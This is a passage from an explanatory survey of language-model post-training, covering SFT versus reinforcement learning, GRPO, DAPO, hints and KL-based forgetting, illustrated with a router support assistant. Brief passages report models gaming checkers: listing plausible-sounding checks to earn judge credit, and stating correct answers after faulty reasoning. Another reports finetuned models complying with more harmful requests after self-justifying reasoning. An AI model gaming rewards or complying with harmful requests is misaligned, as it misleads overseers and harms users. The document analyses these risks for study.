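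That large saving may not carry over to the fault reports. A few examples can show a model that it should answer a question instead of continuing a passage, but they are less likely to teach an assistant that already answers questions how to diagnose a fault it doesn't understand.

The choice of demonstrations also matters. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) compared sets of correct solutions that reached the answer by varied routes with sets that used similar routes. A rule-based program converted each solution's sequence of steps into a numerical fingerprint. From the same pool, they selected solutions with either widely spaced fingerprints or fingerprints from a single dense region. They finetuned a model on each set, then gave both models the same reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

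On puzzle types that the SFT data left out, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on diverse solutions solved 16.9 percentage points more problems within eight attempts than the one trained on deliberately repetitive solutions. Both models did train on those puzzle types during reinforcement learning. Across all puzzle types, the diverse model solved 1,133 problems that the other missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. These figures come from single runs, and the repetitive training set is a weak baseline. On three public collections, selecting for diversity raised the average score by 1.2 to 10.8 per cent relative to random selection and four other selection methods.

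The proposed explanation is that varied demonstrations give GRPO more prompts with both right and wrong answers. Average accuracy doesn't measure this. Two models can both have an accuracy of 50 per cent when one always solves half its prompts and never solves the rest, which gives no mixed results, and the other solves every prompt half the time, which gives mixed results on almost all of them. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied demonstrations gave mixed results on 54.7 per cent of 64 maths prompts and the other model on 46.9 per cent. The difference of five prompts fits the explanation but is too small to confirm it.

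This remedy would mainly take up the support company's staff time. It could also make the assistant less accurate on unfamiliar reports, as in the last section, where SFT on pictures that a model always mislabelled hurt its accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. The company could sensibly start with a few dozen varied, carefully checked diagnoses and see whether the assistant then occasionally solves some of the other reports.

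### Sampling more answers to hard prompts

If the assistant can solve a report but rarely does, the company can simply try more often. The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, so a 95 per cent chance requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The last column of the table shows the average number of attempts if the company stops at the first success and gives up at the limit in the middle column.

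| Pass rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success | Average if sampling stops at the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 95 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 950 |

Sampling 299 answers to every prompt would waste most of them on easy questions. Adaptive methods sample a few answers to each prompt, then use the results to allocate the rest. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) uses a simple version to measure how many attempts maths questions need. It samples one answer to every question, then keeps sampling answers to the unsolved ones, up to a limit. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) samples more answers to harder prompts during training. The method of Yao and colleagues, which also accounts for the size of each prompt's gradient, made rejection-sampling finetuning on maths problems converge two to four times as fast.

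Stopping at the first success inflates the measured pass rate. A report with a true pass rate of 5 per cent would show an average success share of about 16 per cent, because lucky early successes produce very small groups with high success shares. If the company uses that average as GRPO's baseline, the baseline will be too high, so the company should estimate it with a method that corrects for the stopping rule.

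A hard prompt's influence also grows much more slowly than the number of samples, if it grows at all. At a pass rate of 0.01, raising the group size from 8 to 299 increases GRPO's expected factor from about 0.026 to 0.094, or 3.6 times the influence for 37 times as many samples. That is still far below the factor of 0.46 for a prompt the model solves half the time, with only eight samples. For REINFORCE, extra samples make the gradient estimate less noisy but leave its expected size at $p(1-p)$, which is why Razin and colleagues' exact gradients didn't help.

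Prompts that the model can never solve waste the most attempts. In the earlier example, the company had 200 fault reports with a pass rate of zero and 300 with a pass rate of 0.1, and about 129 of the 300 showed no success in eight attempts. If the company allowed up to 21 more attempts on every report without a success, it would find a correct diagnosis for about 115 of the 129. This would take roughly 5,350 extra answers, including 4,200 for reports the assistant can't diagnose. A limit on attempts is therefore essential, and the reports that reach it need a different remedy.

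### Replacing zero-variance groups

*DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, takes the opposite approach and skips prompts that give no useful result. It samples 16 answers to each maths problem, checks them with a program, discards problems whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch. Each update therefore uses the same number of informative problems, even late in training, when the model answers more and more problems correctly every time.

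When the developers added this step to their recipe for a 32-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition of 30 problems, rose from 42 to 50 per cent. They had already made four other changes, so the eight-point gain is what this step added on top of those. Training also reached the same performance in fewer steps, but each step needs more sampling. If 44 per cent of groups are uniform, as Bay and Yearick calculated for one maths collection with groups of eight, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many answers.

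With 16 answers, a problem with a pass rate of 0.05 produces no mixed group 44 per cent of the time, and one with a pass rate of 0.01 produces none 85 per cent of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* criticises DAPO for this and argues that it biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. Plain GRPO has this bias too. Replacing the uniform groups gives the model more updates from problems it can partly solve, but doesn't help it learn from problems it can't solve.

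*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) modifies DAPO to give extra weight to the rare correct answers to hard problems. The change takes fewer than 30 lines of code, but it has no effect on a problem until the model finds a correct answer.

If the company uses DAPO, it should keep a list of the fault reports that the algorithm repeatedly discards because every sampled answer is wrong. Without that list, the company may not notice that the assistant never learns from one kind of fault, since every batch will still look full and varied.

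### Hints and partial credit

Hints make correct answers more likely during training. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a problem about the number bases $b>9$ in which "17" divides "97". The two numerals stand for $b+7$ and $9b+7$. Without help, a model may expand them incorrectly in every attempt. A strong hint points it to the step

$$(9b+7)-9(b+7)=-56,$$

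so $b+7$ must divide 56. The possible bases are 21 and 49, and their sum, 70, is the required answer. The hint doesn't change the checker or the reward, but it makes a mix of right and wrong answers more likely, so GRPO has a gradient again. At test time the model gets no hints.

The obvious risk is that the model learns to solve problems only with the hint. We can say how much a hinted success tells us about unhinted performance. Let $p_h$ be the pass rate with the hint and $p$ the pass rate without it. For the correct answers that the model gives with the hint, let $\rho$ be the average of

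$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,h)}{\pi(y\mid x)},$$

which measures how much more likely the hint made them. Then, by Jensen's inequality,

$$p\ge p_h\,e^{-\rho}.$$

If the hinted pass rate is 80 per cent and $\rho=1$, the model must solve the problem at least 29 per cent of the time without the hint. If $\rho=5$, this guaranteed minimum falls to 0.5 per cent. A hint that gives away the answer may be almost useless even if it produces many successes.

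*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same idea to train a model that writes hints. The hint writer sees the problem, a failed attempt and the reference solution. It earns more reward when its hints lead to a mix of successes and failures, and when the solver's successes depend less on the hint. *XRPO* (2025) instead adds solved examples of similar problems to the prompt when every attempt at a problem has failed. The company could use old fault reports as examples in the same way, provided they are correct and don't contain the diagnosis it wants the assistant to find.

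Giving the model the final answer is riskier. In preliminary experiments, Yao and colleagues found that models that were given the answer to a maths problem often wrote faulty reasoning and then stated the correct answer. A checker that tests only the final answer would accept these responses.

An experiment with partial credit tests whether the gains from temporary help can last. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. One version of the model earned a reward only for the right answer, 117. Another also earned partial credit whenever a language-model judge found one of five useful steps in its solution. In the final test, only the right answer counted.

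| Training | Correct in 128 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9% |
| Reward for the right answer only | 10.2% |
| Partial credit as well | 92.2% |

The improvement clearly persisted after the partial credit was removed. But training and testing used the same problem, and Clay and colleagues could list its useful steps in advance. Applying this method to router faults would require a separate list of diagnostic checks for each type of fault. If the judge gave credit for checks that merely sound plausible, the assistant could learn to list checks without finding the fault.

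### Penalising some failures more than others

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, tried to make use of groups in which every answer is wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps and compared failed attempts at problems the model solved soon afterwards with failed attempts at problems it continued to fail. The model was more uncertain near the beginning of its failed answers to the problems it soon solved.

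They measure this with a ratio. At each token, the entropy $H_t$ describes how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are, and $e^{H_t}$ is roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between. The signal is

$$u=\frac{\text{average of } e^{H_t}\text{ over the first fifth of the answer}}{\text{average of } e^{H_t}\text{ over the whole answer}}.$$

Their method, Negative-Augmented Policy Optimization (NAPO), leaves GRPO unchanged for any group with a correct answer. In an all-wrong group, it gives each answer the weight

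$$-\frac{u-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}.$$

If four wrong diagnoses have ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, their weights are 0, −0.2, −0.6 and −1. The answer with the most early uncertainty gets the largest penalty, even though this kind of failure is most often followed by success. The rationale is that the model still gave alternatives some probability early in this answer, so making the answer less likely can shift probability to a better one. When the model gives a wrong token a probability close to 1, the gradient for that token is tiny, so a penalty has little effect.

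The case for NAPO depends mostly on its results, because the theory only loosely supports the method. The theory concerns the total uncertainty in an answer, while $u$ measures when that uncertainty occurs. The rescaling also gives at least one answer in every group the full penalty, even if the four ratios differ only by noise.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt and the percentage solved in at least one of 256 attempts (pass@256). Math-Beyond is a set of problems chosen to be difficult for existing models.

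| Test set | GRPO, one attempt | NAPO, one attempt | Untrained model, 256 | GRPO, 256 | NAPO, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| AIME2025 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| AMC23 | 73.5 | 71.4 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Math-Beyond | 13.4 | 13.5 | 39.8 | 33.7 | 35.9 |

NAPO's headline gains over GRPO, 10.0 points on AIME24 and 6.6 on AIME2025, amount to three and two problems, because each competition has 30. With one attempt per problem, NAPO did slightly worse than GRPO on two of the four sets. Zhu and colleagues evaluated the trained models repeatedly but did not repeat the training, so another training run might give a different result. With a Llama model, pass@256 rose by 4.4 points on AIME24 and fell by 6.7 on AIME2025.

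The comparison with uniform penalties is more persuasive. NAPO led the uniform penalty by 17.5 points on AIME24 at 256 attempts when the penalty gave every answer in an all-wrong group a weight of −0.1, and by 17 to 30 points on all four sets when the weight was −1. Simply penalizing every failure seems to do harm, as it did with REINFORCE in the last section, and ranking the failures seems to avoid much of it.

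NAPO needs no extra answers and adds only about 0.03 per cent to the time per step. However, its signal is weak outside mathematics. On programming problems, a related measure ranked a problem that was soon solved above one that stayed unsolved about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. NAPO is therefore unlikely to pick out the support company's promising fault reports reliably.

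### Does reinforcement learning make new problems solvable?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

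An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. Training raises the first problem's pass rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second's to zero. Average accuracy rises from 6 to 45 per cent, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts falls from nearly 100 per cent to 50.

Lucky guesses could inflate the original model's score when it has so many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read its reasoning on the grade-school maths problems it solved less than 5 per cent of the time. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. The same was true for five of the six hardest AIME problems. Guessing therefore probably explains only a little of the result.

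They also found that six reinforcement learning algorithms performed similarly, and that distillation, which is finetuning on a stronger model's solutions, could extend the set of problems a model solves. The distillation result fits the earlier algebra, in which training on a demonstration can change the model even when its pass rate is zero.

The later paper *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) samples many answers to find the problems near or beyond a model's limit, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then runs reinforcement learning. This raised both single-attempt accuracy and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The result is good evidence that a training pipeline can get a model to solve problems the original model couldn't, but weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues, because the new reasoning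 may have come from the teacher, as it does in distillation.

NAPO, which has no teacher, beat the untrained model on both AIME sets with 256 attempts. Even plain GRPO solved two more AIME2025 problems than the untrained model. But the untrained model still led on the larger Math-Beyond set and on AMC23, so these results suggest only that the pattern has exceptions.

Clay and colleagues present their partial-credit result as a direct challenge to Yue and colleagues. Their experiment clearly shows that better rewards can make rare success reliable, but not that the model solved something previously out of reach. The untrained model already solved the problem in 3.9 per cent of attempts, so a test with 128 attempts would have counted it as solvable. When they trained the model to avoid the right answer before giving it partial credit, its pass rate started at zero and stayed there, although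 its average partial score rose.

The dispute is partly about how to distinguish problems the model cannot solve from those it rarely solves. A problem with a pass rate of one in 10,000 will usually look unsolvable in 256 attempts, and if training raises the rate to one in ten, it will look newly solved. On current evidence, rewarding only final answers mostly makes the model produce more reliably the solutions it already finds occasionally. There is better evidence for using teachers and demonstrations to add new solutions.

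For the company, making the assistant more reliable is often worth more than increasing the number of faults it can ever diagnose. A customer gets one reply, so raising the pass rate on a fault from 5 to 95 per cent is a large improvement, even if the assistant would already have found the diagnosis within 256 attempts. If the assistant never finds the diagnosis, the company should pay for demonstrations before paying for more samples.

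### When the prompt is at fault

A prompt can look impossible because its answer key is wrong. Suppose the key lists firmware as the cause of a fault that actually came from the power supply, and the assistant answers "firmware" 1 per cent of the time. With eight answers, the chance that at least one matches the faulty key is about 8 per cent. With 299 answers it is 95 per cent, and GRPO then reinforces the wrong diagnosis. Hints drawn from the faulty key would make that diagnosis even more likely, and SFT would teach it directly. The company should therefore check a report before spending extra effort on it.

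The key may be wrong if most of the assistant's answers agree with each other but not with the key. Two staff members should then diagnose the fault without seeing the key or the assistant's answers. If they agree with the assistant, the company should correct the key and put the report back into training.

Sometimes a model fails a prompt because the checker misreads its answer or the length limit cuts it off. The DAPO developers rewrote maths problems so that every answer was a whole number, because programs often misread complicated expressions. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt b)/c$, for example, they changed the required answer to $a+b+c$. They also found that penalising answers cut off at the length limit could punish sound reasoning. Ignoring those answers during training raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36 per cent, before they made any other changes.

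When the reward is learned, low scores alone are no reason to repair or remove a prompt, as the refund requests showed. But if staff consistently prefer the lower-scoring replies, the company should collect new comparisons and leave the affected prompts out of reinforcement learning until it has retrained the reward model.

Unclear prompts need more care, because customers write unclear messages too. If a customer says only that "the light is red" and several routers have a red light, no diagnosis can be reliably correct. Adding the name of the router would make the prompt solvable but less like real use. It would be better to keep the message and change the grading criterion so that asking which router the customer has counts as the right answer. The company should remove a message only if staff can't agree on any acceptable reply, or if the message came from a damaged record and no customer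 would send it.

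## Supervised or reinforcement finetuning for unfamiliar inputs

Customers will send the router company messages unlike anything in its archive, however carefully the company repairs it. Many researchers believe that reinforcement learning prepares a model for unfamiliar inputs better than SFT does. An early test of that belief used rewards learned from human preferences, but most of the later dispute has been about tasks that a program can check.

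### An early test with learned rewards

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared three methods using the language model LLaMA 7B. The first was SFT. The second was full RLHF, which trained the SFT model further using PPO and a learned reward. The third was best-of-16 sampling, which took 16 answers from the SFT model and returned the one the reward model scored highest, without further training.

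Kirk and colleagues used two tasks. For summarisation, the models learned from about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and about 64,000 human comparisons, and the unfamiliar test set was news articles. For instruction following, they took existing models trained on machine-written instructions and tested them on AlpacaEval, which draws on several public collections, and on a harder set of multi-step instructions. GPT-4 judged how often a model's answer was better than a reference answer.

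RLHF beat SFT on every test set, familiar or not. But a higher score on unfamiliar inputs doesn't always mean better generalisation. If one assistant falls from 60 to 45 and another from 50 to 35, the first is more useful, yet both have lost 15 points. All three methods lost about as much as each other on news articles, and likewise on AlpacaEval. In direct comparisons, though, the win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against SFT were slightly higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions, by about 3.5 points. RLHF held up much better than SFT only on the instructions with several steps.

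The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the RLHF models had learned from everything the SFT models had, plus human preference data. Best-of-16 helps separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data, since it uses the same reward model but no reinforcement learning. It beat RLHF on summaries and lost on instructions, so the preference data probably accounts for a good part of RLHF's lead over SFT.

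The reward model lost little accuracy in the change from Reddit to news. It agreed with human choices 75.8 per cent of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6 per cent on news, where the annotators also agreed less with each other. Kirk and colleagues therefore attribute best-of-16's lower score on news to the SFT model that wrote the candidates. A support assistant's reward model might lose more accuracy on questions about a new router, but the company can measure this in the same way.

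When the models wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than SFT summaries. There was no real difference in a measure of whether the summaries contradicted each other. RLHF also made summaries of different posts more alike, but to a lesser extent. Increasing the penalty for drifting from the SFT model lowered both the quality and the variety of the summaries.

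Later work supports the finding about variety. Yue and colleagues found, for example, that trained models solved fewer problems than the original models when both had many attempts, although that training used verifiable rewards. The claim about generalisation has needed more revision.

### Changed rules and fixed prompts

The slogan for the later dispute comes from the title of Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and a navigation task, then tested it on altered versions of both. In the card game, the model combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation task used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Other tests changed the colour of the suits or moved the route from New York to other cities.

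Both methods started from the same SFT checkpoint and had equal computing power. Reinforcement learning used PPO with a verifiable reward. The table shows the percentage of card problems solved or, for new directions, the percentage of steps chosen correctly. The last row shows the score on a public navigation benchmark.

| Change between training and test | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
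|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions, scenes as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, scenes as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Suit colour, cards as images | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City, scenes as images | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

SFT made the model worse on every changed task, while reinforcement learning made it better. But with new card values, reinforcement learning gained only about three points, and even that depended on a checking program that told the model what was wrong after each attempt and let it try again. In a separate comparison on the text version, reinforcement learning with ten rounds of checking improved the result under new card values by 5.99 points, while a single round improved it by 0.48. The router company's customers won't check answers repeatedly like this.

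Reinforcement learning also needed SFT. Without it, the Llama model's output was so rambling that the checker could not find an answer to reward, and every run failed. When Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a checkpoint that had received too much SFT, it could not restore performance under the new rules.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of SFT's failure to training prompts that never varied. They trained models on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban commands in training were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompt assigned a number to each direction instead, the SFT model solved none of the puzzles.

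Lin and colleagues then kept the prompt that asked for numbers but made the program accept only the old words. The model solved 93 per cent of these puzzles. It could still play Sokoban well, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

To fix this, they replaced the commands with four random words for each training example and explained the words in the prompt. They also tried demonstrations that included written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that the Qwen model solved.

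| Training | Usual commands | Numbers as commands | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT on answers, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Training on varied commands taught the model to handle new instructions but didn't help with harder puzzles, for which it needed examples of worked reasoning. When the training data included both, supervised finetuning (SFT) beat reinforcement learning on nearly every test in the two games. The main exception was the card game with five cards, where the Llama model scored 37 per cent with reinforcement learning and 23 per cent with SFT.

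Two features of the experiment favour SFT. The written reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each game with reinforcement learning, so SFT was partly copying the output of reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning baseline was also weak in places, bringing the Llama model to only 43 per cent on the Sokoban puzzles it had trained on. The results refute the claim that SFT can only memorise, but are less convincing evidence that it beats well-run reinforcement learning.

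Suppose a company trains an assistant on prompts whose standing instructions all allow refunds for 30 days. Supervised finetuning may teach the assistant the number 30 instead of teaching it to read the instructions, and the company would discover this only when it changed the policy to 14 days. The company should therefore write training examples with several refund periods and change the correct answers to match.

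### Giving SFT as much data as reinforcement learning

GRPO generates many answers to each prompt, while an SFT dataset often contains one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, made the most direct attempt to remove this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a verifiable reward and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning, including science and planning. GRPO raised the average score there from 33.8 to 43.8.

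SFT with one correct answer per problem matched GRPO on mathematics but fell short on the other tasks. Hou and colleagues then enlarged the SFT dataset to about 39,000 correct answers, as many as GRPO had produced during training, and SFT came close to GRPO on the other tasks. When they added about 98,000 answers that count as wrong under GRPO's reward, bringing the total to the number GRPO had used, SFT did about as well as GRPO.

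Surprisingly, imitating wrong answers helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that these answers still contain useful steps. They also had another model label the method used in each solution. The labels covered 138 distinct methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on these datasets used those methods more often on the new tasks.

Some of GRPO's improvement may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where most questions have ten options, the untrained model scored 9.2 per cent, about what guessing would give. GRPO raised this to 45.7, while SFT on one answer per problem from the larger Qwen3-14B lowered it to 1.1. A model that scores far below chance is probably failing to give its answer in the form the test expects. MMLU-Pro accounts for about three of the ten points that GRPO added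 to the average.

The source of the answers mattered as well as their number. With one answer per problem, answers from the GRPO-trained model worked better than answers from Qwen3-14B, and a 70/30 mixture of the two worked best. With the full number of answers, the best mixture was 90/10, and SFT on it did better than GRPO. But a developer who follows this recipe must first run reinforcement learning to produce most of the data.

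That probably explains why Hou and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Chaudhry, who also gave both methods the same number of answers and still found GRPO about nine points ahead. Chaudhry's answers came from the untrained model. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks, but together they suggest that SFT can pass on what reinforcement learning has found more easily than it can do the searching itself.

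SFT may also look worse than it is when developers stop training too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, results on unrelated tasks had improved little or fallen, but after eight passes most were above the starting level. For example, accuracy rose from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent on a coding benchmark.

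Longer training doesn't make up for poor data. When Ren and colleagues used a collection with lower-quality solutions instead, coding accuracy fell to 20.4 per cent. Weaker models gained less from the good data and sometimes learned only to write at greater length. A serious side effect of the good data was that the finetuned models complied with more harmful requests, often after generating written reasoning that justified doing so. The effect was much smaller when the training examples left the reasoning out. These figures compare SFT with the starting model, so they can't show that SFT equals reinforcement learning. The router company still has a reason to test for safety again after any finetuning on reasoning, even if all the examples concerned router faults.

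### Staying close to the starting model

A popular explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage is that it changes the model less. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to answers that are likely under $P$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ usually gives a different number.

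Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used KL divergence to study forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for SFT and for GRPO. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. On unrelated benchmarks, the GRPO models kept much more of their old ability than SFT models with the same accuracy on the new task.

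To find out why, they ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind, so many different behaviours were equally correct. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and its accuracy on clothing showed how much it forgot.

The KL divergence between the original and finetuned networks, measured on the digits, closely predicted forgetting. A single curve fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning and explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71 per cent. No other measure tested, such as the size of the parameter change, predicted it as well.

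Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels for the digits would change the network least, and trained on them with SFT. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning also caused no more forgetting than the reinforcement learning had. The choice of answers therefore affected forgetting more than the choice of training algorithm did.

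Sampling from the model favours answers close to its current behaviour because it produces its usual wordings more often. Suppose the assistant declines a refund correctly in its usual wording 48 per cent of the time, correctly in a rarer wording 12 per cent of the time, and wrongly 40 per cent of the time. If the company keeps only the correct answers, the two wordings make up 80 and 20 per cent of what remains. Training the assistant to match that distribution moves it by a divergence of $\log(1/0.6)\approx0.51$. If staff always write the rarer wording, SFT on their answers moves the assistant by $\log(1/0.12)\approx2.12$, without making it any more accurate than training on the filtered samples would.

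In general, let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $p$ its pass rate on a prompt, and $\pi_0^+$ the distribution of its correct answers. For any distribution $q$ that contains only correct answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac1p+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0^+).$$

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the extra change that comes from using someone else's answers. The first term is 0.69 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 3.0 for one it solves one time in twenty. Hard prompts therefore require a larger change under any algorithm. This may partly explain why the labels Lu and colleagues used for pictures their model always got wrong did so much damage.

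Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training finds the nearest fully correct model, but only under conditions that real networks don't meet exactly. The proof also uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicts forgetting. This hardly mattered in the digit experiment, where the direction used in the proof still explained 93 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

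They also tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it learns from wrong answers. On the science questions, a version of REINFORCE that used only correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. An offline method that learned from fixed pairs of good and bad answers forgot about as much as SFT. The advantage came from training on fresh samples from the current model. Rejection-sampling finetuning should therefore give similar protection if the company keeps drawing new answers, while DPO on an old set of comparisons probably won't.

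### Less forgetting or better learning?

Shenfeld and colleagues measured whether models kept abilities they already had. The company also wants to know whether the assistant will handle messages that neither the original model nor the training prompts prepared it for. The finetuned model's closeness to the original explains this far less well.

The navigation results show both effects. The starting checkpoint already chose 80.8 per cent of steps correctly with the new directions. SFT reduced this to 1.3 per cent, which looks like forgetting. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8 per cent. Staying close to the starting model can't by itself explain this 11-point gain, because an unchanged model would have stayed at 80.8.

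Lin and colleagues tested closeness more directly by penalising SFT for moving away from the original model. The penalty helped the models follow new instructions, but less than varied prompts did. It also slightly reduced accuracy on the training puzzles and on harder ones. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made RLHF worse. The best mixtures in the experiments by Hou and colleagues included some answers from a different model, which suggests that closeness is not all that matters.

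Staying close to the original model is therefore a good explanation of why on-policy training forgets less. Forgetting matters to the company because many unfamiliar messages ask for things the original model could already do. If that model can answer a question in Portuguese, finetuning on English emails should not take that ability away. But a model can stay close to the original without learning anything about a fault in a router that didn't exist during pretraining.

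*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a model on its own answers can also narrow its style. The researchers trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematics data, in which some solutions were short computer programs and others were prose. They then finetuned the models with PPO, GRPO and a form of rejection sampling, rewarding correct answers.

Each model soon came to use mostly one of the styles from its pretraining. Smaller models tended to use code and larger ones prose, even when they had learned from the same mixture. Concentrating on one style was often useful, since accuracy usually improved and training on easier problems also helped with harder ones. The risk for the company is that the style suits the training prompts but not the customers. Training on an archive of formal emails may reward long, numbered replies, which the assistant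 may then send to someone who typed four words on a phone.

### Preparing for the worst mix of prompts

The methods so far train on a fixed mix of prompts and hope for the best. Distributionally robust optimisation instead trains for the worst mix within a chosen distance of the training data. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply it to the reward model, PPO and DPO. For the reward model, the objective is

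$$\min_r\;\max_{D:\,\mathrm{TV}(D,D_{\mathrm{train}})\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the usual loss on a human comparison. TV is the total variation distance, which here means the share of the data that would have to change to turn one mix into the other. The inner step finds the mix on which the reward model does worst, and the outer step improves the reward model on that mix.

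In practice, the algorithm reweights the examples in each batch. With ten comparisons, each normally has a weight of 0.1. If $\rho=0.2$, the worst mix moves all the weight from the two comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest loss, which then has a weight of 0.3. The other seven keep 0.1. If $\rho$ is close to 1, the algorithm trains on a single comparison from each batch.

Mandal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on 400,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. A small $\rho$ improved the results slightly.

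| Reward model | Difficult chat | Reasoning | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| Robust, $\rho=0.2$ | 42.5 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| Robust, $\rho=0.4$ | 33.5 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| Robust, $\rho=1$ | 32.3 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

The increase in the average at $\rho=0.2$ is about the size of its standard error, and performance on difficult chat got worse. Larger values of $\rho$ made performance much worse. Robust DPO did better. At $\rho=0.4$, it raised the score on comparisons from an unfamiliar chat benchmark from 61.1 to 64.4. Robust PPO, at its best setting, gained one to two points on each of two unfamiliar test sets.

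Robust PPO raised the reasoning score on RewardBench by ten points, but only a single run was tested. The gain came from one of seven subsets, where accuracy rose from 14.1 to 38.3 per cent, while accuracy fell on the other six. The test also measured only whether the model gave the better of two existing answers a higher probability, so the result is weak evidence of the quality of the answers the model would write.

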